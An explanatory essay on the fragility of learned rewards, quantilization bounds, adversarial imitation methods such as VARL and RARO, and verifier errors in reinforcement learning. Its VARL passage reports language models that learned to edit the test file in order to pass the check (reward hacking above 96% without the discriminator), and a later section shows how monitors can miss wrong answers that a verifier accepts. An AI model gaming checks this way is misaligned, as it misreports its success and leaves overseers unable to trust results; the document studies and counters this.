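Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a learned reward is correct for every valve setting except one, which makes up 0.1% of the data. The other settings have a true reward of 0.7. The rare one has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. The average error is only 0.001, and it would be about the same on a held-out sample of the same data. A policy that maximises the learned reward chooses the rare setting every time and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 0.7.

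Good coverage can rule this out in principle. If the average error is ε and every setting makes up at least a share m of the data, the error for any one setting is at most ε/m. A policy that maximises the learned reward may overrate its own choice and underrate the best one by that much, so for a single decision

shortfall ≤ 2ε/m

With ε = m = 0.001, the limit on the shortfall is 2, which is useless because the shortfall can't exceed 1. With the same m, the average error ε would have to fall to 0.00005 to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. For long runs, the limit also includes the factor 1/(1 − γ), and m is the smallest share of the data that any state-action pair makes up. If some pair never appears in the data, no average error, however small, can guarantee a limit on the shortfall.

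In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge a learned reward by the final performance of the agent trained alongside it. They instead used learned rewards to train new policies from scratch, and found failures in both small tabular problems and continuous control. A reward can therefore work for one agent without capturing the intended behaviour.

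In the valve example, the model's error did serious harm only because the policy chose the rare setting a thousand times as often as it appeared in the data. Imitation roughly caps this ratio. With a cap of ten for every setting, the model's average error on the policy's choices would be at most 0.01.

### Imitation as limited optimisation

Jessica Taylor developed this idea into the quantilizer, which ranks ordinary actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

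Let B(a) be the probability that ordinary behaviour includes action a, and T(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Sampling from the top fraction q means discarding the other actions and dividing the remaining probabilities by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

T(a) ≤ B(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

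Σ T(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a) · h(a)

Taking the top 10% therefore raises the expected unmeasured harm at most tenfold. The plant that buys steam reaches this limit, since the supplier emissions that its score leaves out average 4 tonnes per run over the whole archive and 40 in the top 10%. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may choose an action that no operator would take.

A tenfold increase is acceptable only if ordinary behaviour is already safe enough. The archive may also be too small to show rare harms. If one run in 10,000 ends in an explosion, 1,100 recorded runs probably contain none.

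The assumption that h is never negative matters too. Suppose nine runs in ten bring an unrecorded benefit of 1, while the tenth does unrecorded harm of 9. The average is 0, but if the harmful runs have the best scores, selecting the top tenth leaves an average loss of 9. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's theorem to this case. If ordinary behaviour loses k on average and no action's unrecorded benefit exceeds c, the quantilizer's expected loss is at most

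k/q + (1 − q)c/q

With k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.1, this is 9, as in the example. Among strategies that use only ordinary actions, quantilizers give the best guarantee of this kind. Carey proves that if unrecorded benefits and harms have no limit, only exact imitation of ordinary behaviour gives any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks where the score the agent received differed from the true one. In Hopper, for instance, the agent was rewarded for leaning forward, while the true score measured movement and how long the run lasted. Carey trained the quantilizers by behaviour cloning on the best-scoring human runs. They beat agents trained to maximise the faulty score, which exploited it in all three tasks.

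The benefit over imitating all the runs was less clear. On Hopper, cloning the top 1% of 3,835 runs did substantially better. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse, although pinball was the only task the guarantee covered. The pinball archive had just 380 runs, so a top 1% would contain about four. The guarantee limits the harm from selection but doesn't ensure that selection improves on plain imitation.

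Repeating the selection weakens the limit. If one imitator copies the top tenth of an archive, and a second copies the top tenth of what the first produces, the harm can be 100 times the original. After five rounds, it can be 100,000 times the original. Selecting the best tenth of actions separately at each step has a similar effect, because the factors for the steps multiply.

### Whether the bound survives adversarial training

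PAIL's high-performing set resembles the output of a 0.1-quantilizer. On average, the selected runs cause at most ten times as much harm as runs in the whole archive, but a policy trained on them may exceed that limit.

A small error in matching the runs can already break the limit. Suppose the agent's distribution over complete runs differs from the selected one by a total variation distance of δ, and no run does more harm than h_max. The agent's expected harm is then at most

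10 × (ordinary harm) + δ · h_max

If ordinary runs do 1 unit of harm on average and the worst possible run does 1,000, a distance of 0.05 raises the limit from 10 to 60. The return guarantee for matched occupancy measures has the same weakness because its error term grows with the largest possible reward.

Chance is a problem even for an imitator that copies every decision perfectly. Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by their expected score before any chance events occur, while PAIL selects runs after the results are known. Suppose that in a tenth of all runs, operators raise the pressure to increase output. Demand then stays steady in 90% of these runs, and they all get a top score. In the other 10%, demand drops, and a run gets a top score only if an operator vents the excess gas, which operators do one time in ten. Venting does 1,000 units of harm that the score leaves out.

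| | Ordinary runs | Top-scoring runs | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure raised | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Demand drops after pressure is raised | 10% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Gas vented after the drop | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Expected unmeasured harm | 1 | 11 | 100 |

The top-scoring runs make up 9.1% of the archive, so the harm in them can be at most 11 times the ordinary level, and here it reaches that limit. Nearly all of them happened to have steady demand, which the imitator can't reproduce by copying the operators' decisions. It faces a drop in demand 10% of the time and always vents in response, so it does 100 times the ordinary harm. An adversarial imitator would probably learn the same behaviour, because the examples show no other response to a drop.

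This couldn't happen if each run had only one decision. The imitator would choose each action exactly as often as it appears in the selected runs, so the 1/q limit would hold even if chance affected the result.

Maximising a performance estimate as well as imitation can remove the limit on a policy's possible loss. Carey proves that there is no limit if the policy sometimes takes an action that ordinary behaviour never includes, and the result applies to many methods that maximise a weighted sum of imitation and performance. PAIL's training loss is such a sum, and its policy may favour valve settings that no operator used.

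PAIL's loss penalizes departures from the examples but doesn't limit how far the policy can depart. As the discriminator's output D falls from 0.5 to 0, the imitation term raises the loss by at most 0.69λ. At λ = 0.5, an increase of 0.69 in the estimated value Q offsets this. Q also includes the discriminator's rewards, so if the reward is ln D, a drop in D from 0.5 to 0.001 also lowers the reward by 6.2. A large enough overestimate of Q could still outweigh both penalties.

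A different penalty can restore a limit in simple cases. Suppose a policy makes one decision and maximises its expected score minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the operators' policy, π_old. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to π_old(a) · exp(score(a)/β). If estimated scores lie between 0 and 1, no action becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under π_old, so β = 0.44 keeps the factor below 10 however wrong the estimates are. In a run with several decisions and chance events between them, the factor can grow as it does in the venting example.

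## Adding a check on results to adversarial imitation

Keeping a policy close to its examples limits the damage from a wrong score but doesn't make the results right. For some tasks, a program called a verifier can test the result directly, for instance by running repaired code on a set of inputs. The verifier rejects wrong answers that look like good examples, while the discriminator gives low scores to answers that pass the test in ways the examples never do. Even together, they miss wrong answers that pass the test and look like the examples.

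### Multiplying the test result by D

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two signals to train language models. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), gives each answer the reward

R = pass · D

where pass is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The language model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the learning algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Of the model's answers, the discriminator trains only on those that passed, since D has no effect on the reward for the others.

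One could also add the two signals, much as PAIL uses a weighted sum of imitation and estimated value. Suppose a model can always pass the test by editing it, and D = 0.02 for those answers. Honest attempts have D = 0.5 but solve the problem only 20% of the time.

| | Average reward, product | Average reward, sum |
|---|---|---|
| Edited test | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Honest attempt | 0.10 | 0.70 |

With the sum, editing the test earns more reward than honest attempts unless those attempts succeed over 52% of the time. Doubling the weight of D would reverse the order, but someone would have to find that weight. Damani and colleagues preferred the product because it needs no weight and gives correctness priority.

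The product gives any accepted answer more reward than any rejected one, but it can still favor an approach that is correct less often if its answers look more like the examples. An approach that passes 70% of the time with D = 0.5 earns 0.35 on average, while one that passes 50% of the time with D = 0.8 earns 0.40.

The discriminator's output D also needs a suitable scale. If the reward is pass · g(D), its average is the pass rate times the average of g(D) over the answers that pass. Damani and colleagues compare four choices of g.

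| g(D) | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln D − ln(1 − D), as in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 4.60 |
| −ln(1 − D), as in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.33 | 1 | 9.95 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

AIRL's formula can be negative. An accepted answer with D = 0.1 would then earn −2.20 and a rejected one 0, so the model would learn to fail. GAIL's formula and the square root are always positive but have no upper limit, and a few very high rewards can make updates erratic. D itself is positive and never exceeds 1. With the best discriminator, its average over accepted answers is

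½ − ¼ · Σ (p_E − p_π)² / (p_E + p_π)

where p_E and p_π are the frequencies of an answer among the demonstrations and among the model's accepted answers. The sum is called the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, so a perfect imitator earns half its pass rate. All the experiments used g(D) = D, so its advantage over the other formulas is theoretical. The bounded formula that DAIL uses would also meet both requirements.

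### Where the discriminator helps and where it doesn't

In the first experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained to repair Python programs using 22,000 faulty programs, each with unit tests and a human-written fix. On 500 test programs, VARL raised the share that passed all their unit tests from 50% to 65%, far more than chance would explain. Training on the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy, but that model mostly rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The model trained with VARL made edits about as small as the human fixes.

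Damani and colleagues also trained a model on D alone. It made small, human-like edits, but its accuracy didn't improve. Although the discriminator had thousands of human fixes to learn from, it didn't learn to test for correctness. Their explanation is that the examples directly show how small an edit is but show correctness only implicitly. One wrong character can break a program without making the fix look less human. A discriminator for the gas plant could have the same weakness if small differences in valve settings determine the result.

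This experiment measures accuracy with the same kind of test that supplied the reward. If the unit tests miss a fault, a faulty program counts as correct in both training and the results.

The second experiment used stories, which have no objective test. A language model acted as the verifier by choosing between the trained model's story and a human one, and a different, stronger model judged the final results. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdicts alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human ones. The mix of stories VARL produced was much closer to the human mix.

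The discriminator for stories received short descriptions of plot, characters, coherence, style and originality instead of the full text. When it received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely during training. PARED's designers faced a similar choice of features, so in both cases people decide which aspects of the examples the model should match.

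In the third experiment, the model could manipulate the verifier. The task was to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and the model returned both its solution and the file containing the test, so it could pass by editing the test. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with about 1% of answers passing through an edited test. Training on the verifier alone ended in reward hacking. Even with the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the hacking rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength tested. Damani and colleagues point out that this penalty compares answers token by token, and an answer with an edited test can share most of its tokens with one that leaves the test unchanged.

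The demonstrations for this task came from another language model, and 10% of them also edited the test. If those edits looked like the trained model's own, an ideal discriminator would give them D = 1/2 once they made up 10% of the accepted answers, and would not push the rate down to the observed 1%. The rate may have fallen that far because half of the model answers in the discriminator's training data come from a store that includes earlier answers. The model briefly began to hack around step 30, and those answers could have kept D low for edited tests long after the model stopped hacking. If most of the demonstrations had edited the test, the discriminator would probably have reinforced such edits.

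Damani and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it. Their measures to reduce it included training the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps and then updating it only when its accuracy fell below 80%.

### A critic in place of the verifier

Many tasks have no verifier. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), which trains a language model using expert answers and a critic. The critic receives a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the model, and judges which is the expert's or declares a tie. It can reason in text before giving its verdict. Reinforcement learning trains a single network to act as both model and critic.

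The model earns 1 when the critic picks its answer as the expert's, and the critic earns 1 when it picks correctly. The critic can also declare a tie, which earns both a smaller reward. In the best setting tested on mathematics, a tie earned the critic 0.55, so its best choice was to declare one unless it was more than 55% sure which answer was the expert's. Without this option, a critic facing two equally good answers has to guess, which makes the model's reward noisy.

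The table shows accuracy on two math tasks and the win rate of the model's poems against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5. In Countdown, the model has to make 24 from four numbers. DeepMath is a collection of harder problems.

| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning on expert answers | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
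| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The Countdown gap between RARO and training with a verifier could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On DeepMath, training with a verifier clearly did better.

RARO's critic improved accuracy, whereas VARL's discriminator alone did not. The tasks differ, but the critic can also work through the problem and compare the model's answer with the expert's answer to the same question. In mathematics, an answer that agrees with the expert's is usually right, so the critic can act much like a verifier with an answer key. On DeepMath with the smallest model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.9% when the critic didn't reason and to 36.9% when it judged answers one at a time. Fine-tuning reached 35.7%. With standard errors of almost 2 points, these differences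 are suggestive but not conclusive.

A verifier probably still influenced the mathematical results, because Cai and colleagues used one to measure mathematical performance and kept the checkpoint with the best validation performance for each method.

### Style from examples, task from a formula

Robot researchers often use a discriminator only for style. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space*, train a four-legged robot to jump through a narrow gate. One policy controls the joints, and another tells it how fast to move and turn. The joint policy's reward is

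0.8 · task + 0.2 · style + 0.5 · smoothness

The style reward comes from a discriminator trained on recordings of animal movement and lies between 0 and 1. The task reward has three hand-written terms, for matching the commanded speed, matching the commanded turning rate and lifting the feet high while all four are off the ground. The smoothness term penalises large motor torques, sudden changes in the policy's actions and high joint accelerations.

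Animal recordings can show what a natural jump looks like but not where this robot's gate is, so the formulas supply that part of the goal. With the discriminator, the designers don't have to define natural movement. The speed term rises gradually as the robot gets closer to the commanded speed, unlike a pass-or-fail test, so adding the signals gives useful guidance even to a poor policy.

The weights set the trade-off between accurate speed and natural movement. The speed term is exp(−4e²), where e is the speed error in metres per second. An error of 0.27 reduces the total reward by 0.2, as much as dropping from perfect style to the worst possible. An error of 0.5 reduces it by 0.51, so the robot gets more reward for moving unnaturally at the right speed than for moving naturally with that error.

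Luo and colleagues adjusted the examples as well. They sampled jumps six times as often as slow movements because jumping was difficult to learn. They also chose recordings of pacing instead of trotting, since the robot could extend the trot to high speeds and then had trouble learning to jump. After training, the robot mainly paced at low commanded speeds and used a running jump at high ones. The policy that chooses the speed then needed four more hand-written terms, including one for moving towards the centre of the gate.

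### When the check is wrong

VARL worked despite one faulty verifier, but in that case its discriminator could recognise an edited test. Other verifier errors leave no similar sign for the discriminator to recognise. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training with a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

Suppose the verifier accepts answers X and Y, only one of which is correct. Both earn a reward of 1, so the record of prompts, answers, rewards and updates would be the same whichever was correct. No monitor that uses only this record is guaranteed to identify the wrong answer. No automatic correction based on it is guaranteed to suppress the wrong answer either, because making X rarer helps if X is wrong but does harm if X is correct. Moya and colleagues prove that both limits hold for any length of training. Knowledge from outside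 the record can resolve the ambiguity, and demonstrations provide some if they are mostly correct.

Training can also make accepted errors more common without rewarding them more than correct answers. In a simple model with one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, let p_G and p_H be the probabilities of the first two. The logarithm of p_H/p_G then changes at the rate

(1 − p_G − p_H) · (p_H − p_G)

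The more common of the two accepted answers increases its share. In larger simulations, the outcome also depended on the share of errors among accepted answers at the start. With 10% errors, correctness improved throughout. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 50%, it fell from the beginning.

Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit result. Each prompt included a hint in which that pair was correct and the rest was wrong, so copying the hint always passed. Before this training, the model had learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers.

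The tested remedy has an auditor check whether some of the accepted answers are correct. The algorithm uses these audits to estimate which parameter changes would make accepted errors more likely. It reverses those changes, removes the part that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and applies the rest to the model. If only a quarter of accepted answers are audited, each error found counts four times. The table shows averages over five training runs.

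| | Accepted | Correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.5% | 30.5% | – |
| Verifier alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| Every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| A quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

Training on the verifier alone seemed to work almost perfectly when judged only by the acceptance rate. Seventy-two audits were enough to reverse the outcome. A simpler correction, which didn't protect the acceptance rate, took longer to reach similar accuracy.

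The auditors in this experiment never made mistakes, and errors were common from the start, so even a few audits would find some. But if only one accepted answer in 1,000 were wrong, 72 random audits would find no errors about 93% of the time. Moya and colleagues didn't test a discriminator on this task, and one might not have helped much, because copied and correct answers are both strings of 12 digits, and telling them apart requires applying the rule. In the number task, a discriminator only had to notice that the test file had changed.

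A plant that counts only its own emissions could similarly audit a random quarter of its high-scoring runs by calculating the suppliers' emissions. The audits would reveal the problem with bought steam, but only if someone knew to include suppliers.

### How much written reward comes back

None of these systems relies on examples alone. The table lists what else people supplied and the numbers they had to set to balance the parts of the reward or the training.

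| System | Supplied besides the examples | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|
| VARL, bug fixing | Unit tests for each program | None |
| VARL, stories | Instructions for a judge and for a model that describes stories | Weight for staying close to the starting model |
| RARO | A way to choose checkpoints | Two tie rewards and the balance between training the model and the critic |
| Jumping robot | Ten formulas for task and smoothness | 14 weights and ratios |
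| Audit correction | A verifier and 72 to 293 correctness labels per run | Strength of the correction |

The number of formulas is only a rough measure of the work a check requires. The robot's designers wrote their formulas once, while bug fixing needed tests for thousands of programs. Those tests came with an existing collection, but a new application might have none. The story judge needed only written instructions, but its bias toward ominous stories shows that such a check can be wrong in ways its designers did not intend.

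For the gas plant, the closest thing to a verifier is the outcome score of a real run. Designers could multiply D by a pass-or-fail result based on whether that score exceeds a chosen threshold, but an untried policy has no real runs to score. If the result came from PAIL's learned estimate V(τ) instead, settings with a low D would earn little reward. Settings that resemble the good runs would still earn reward if V overestimated their scores.
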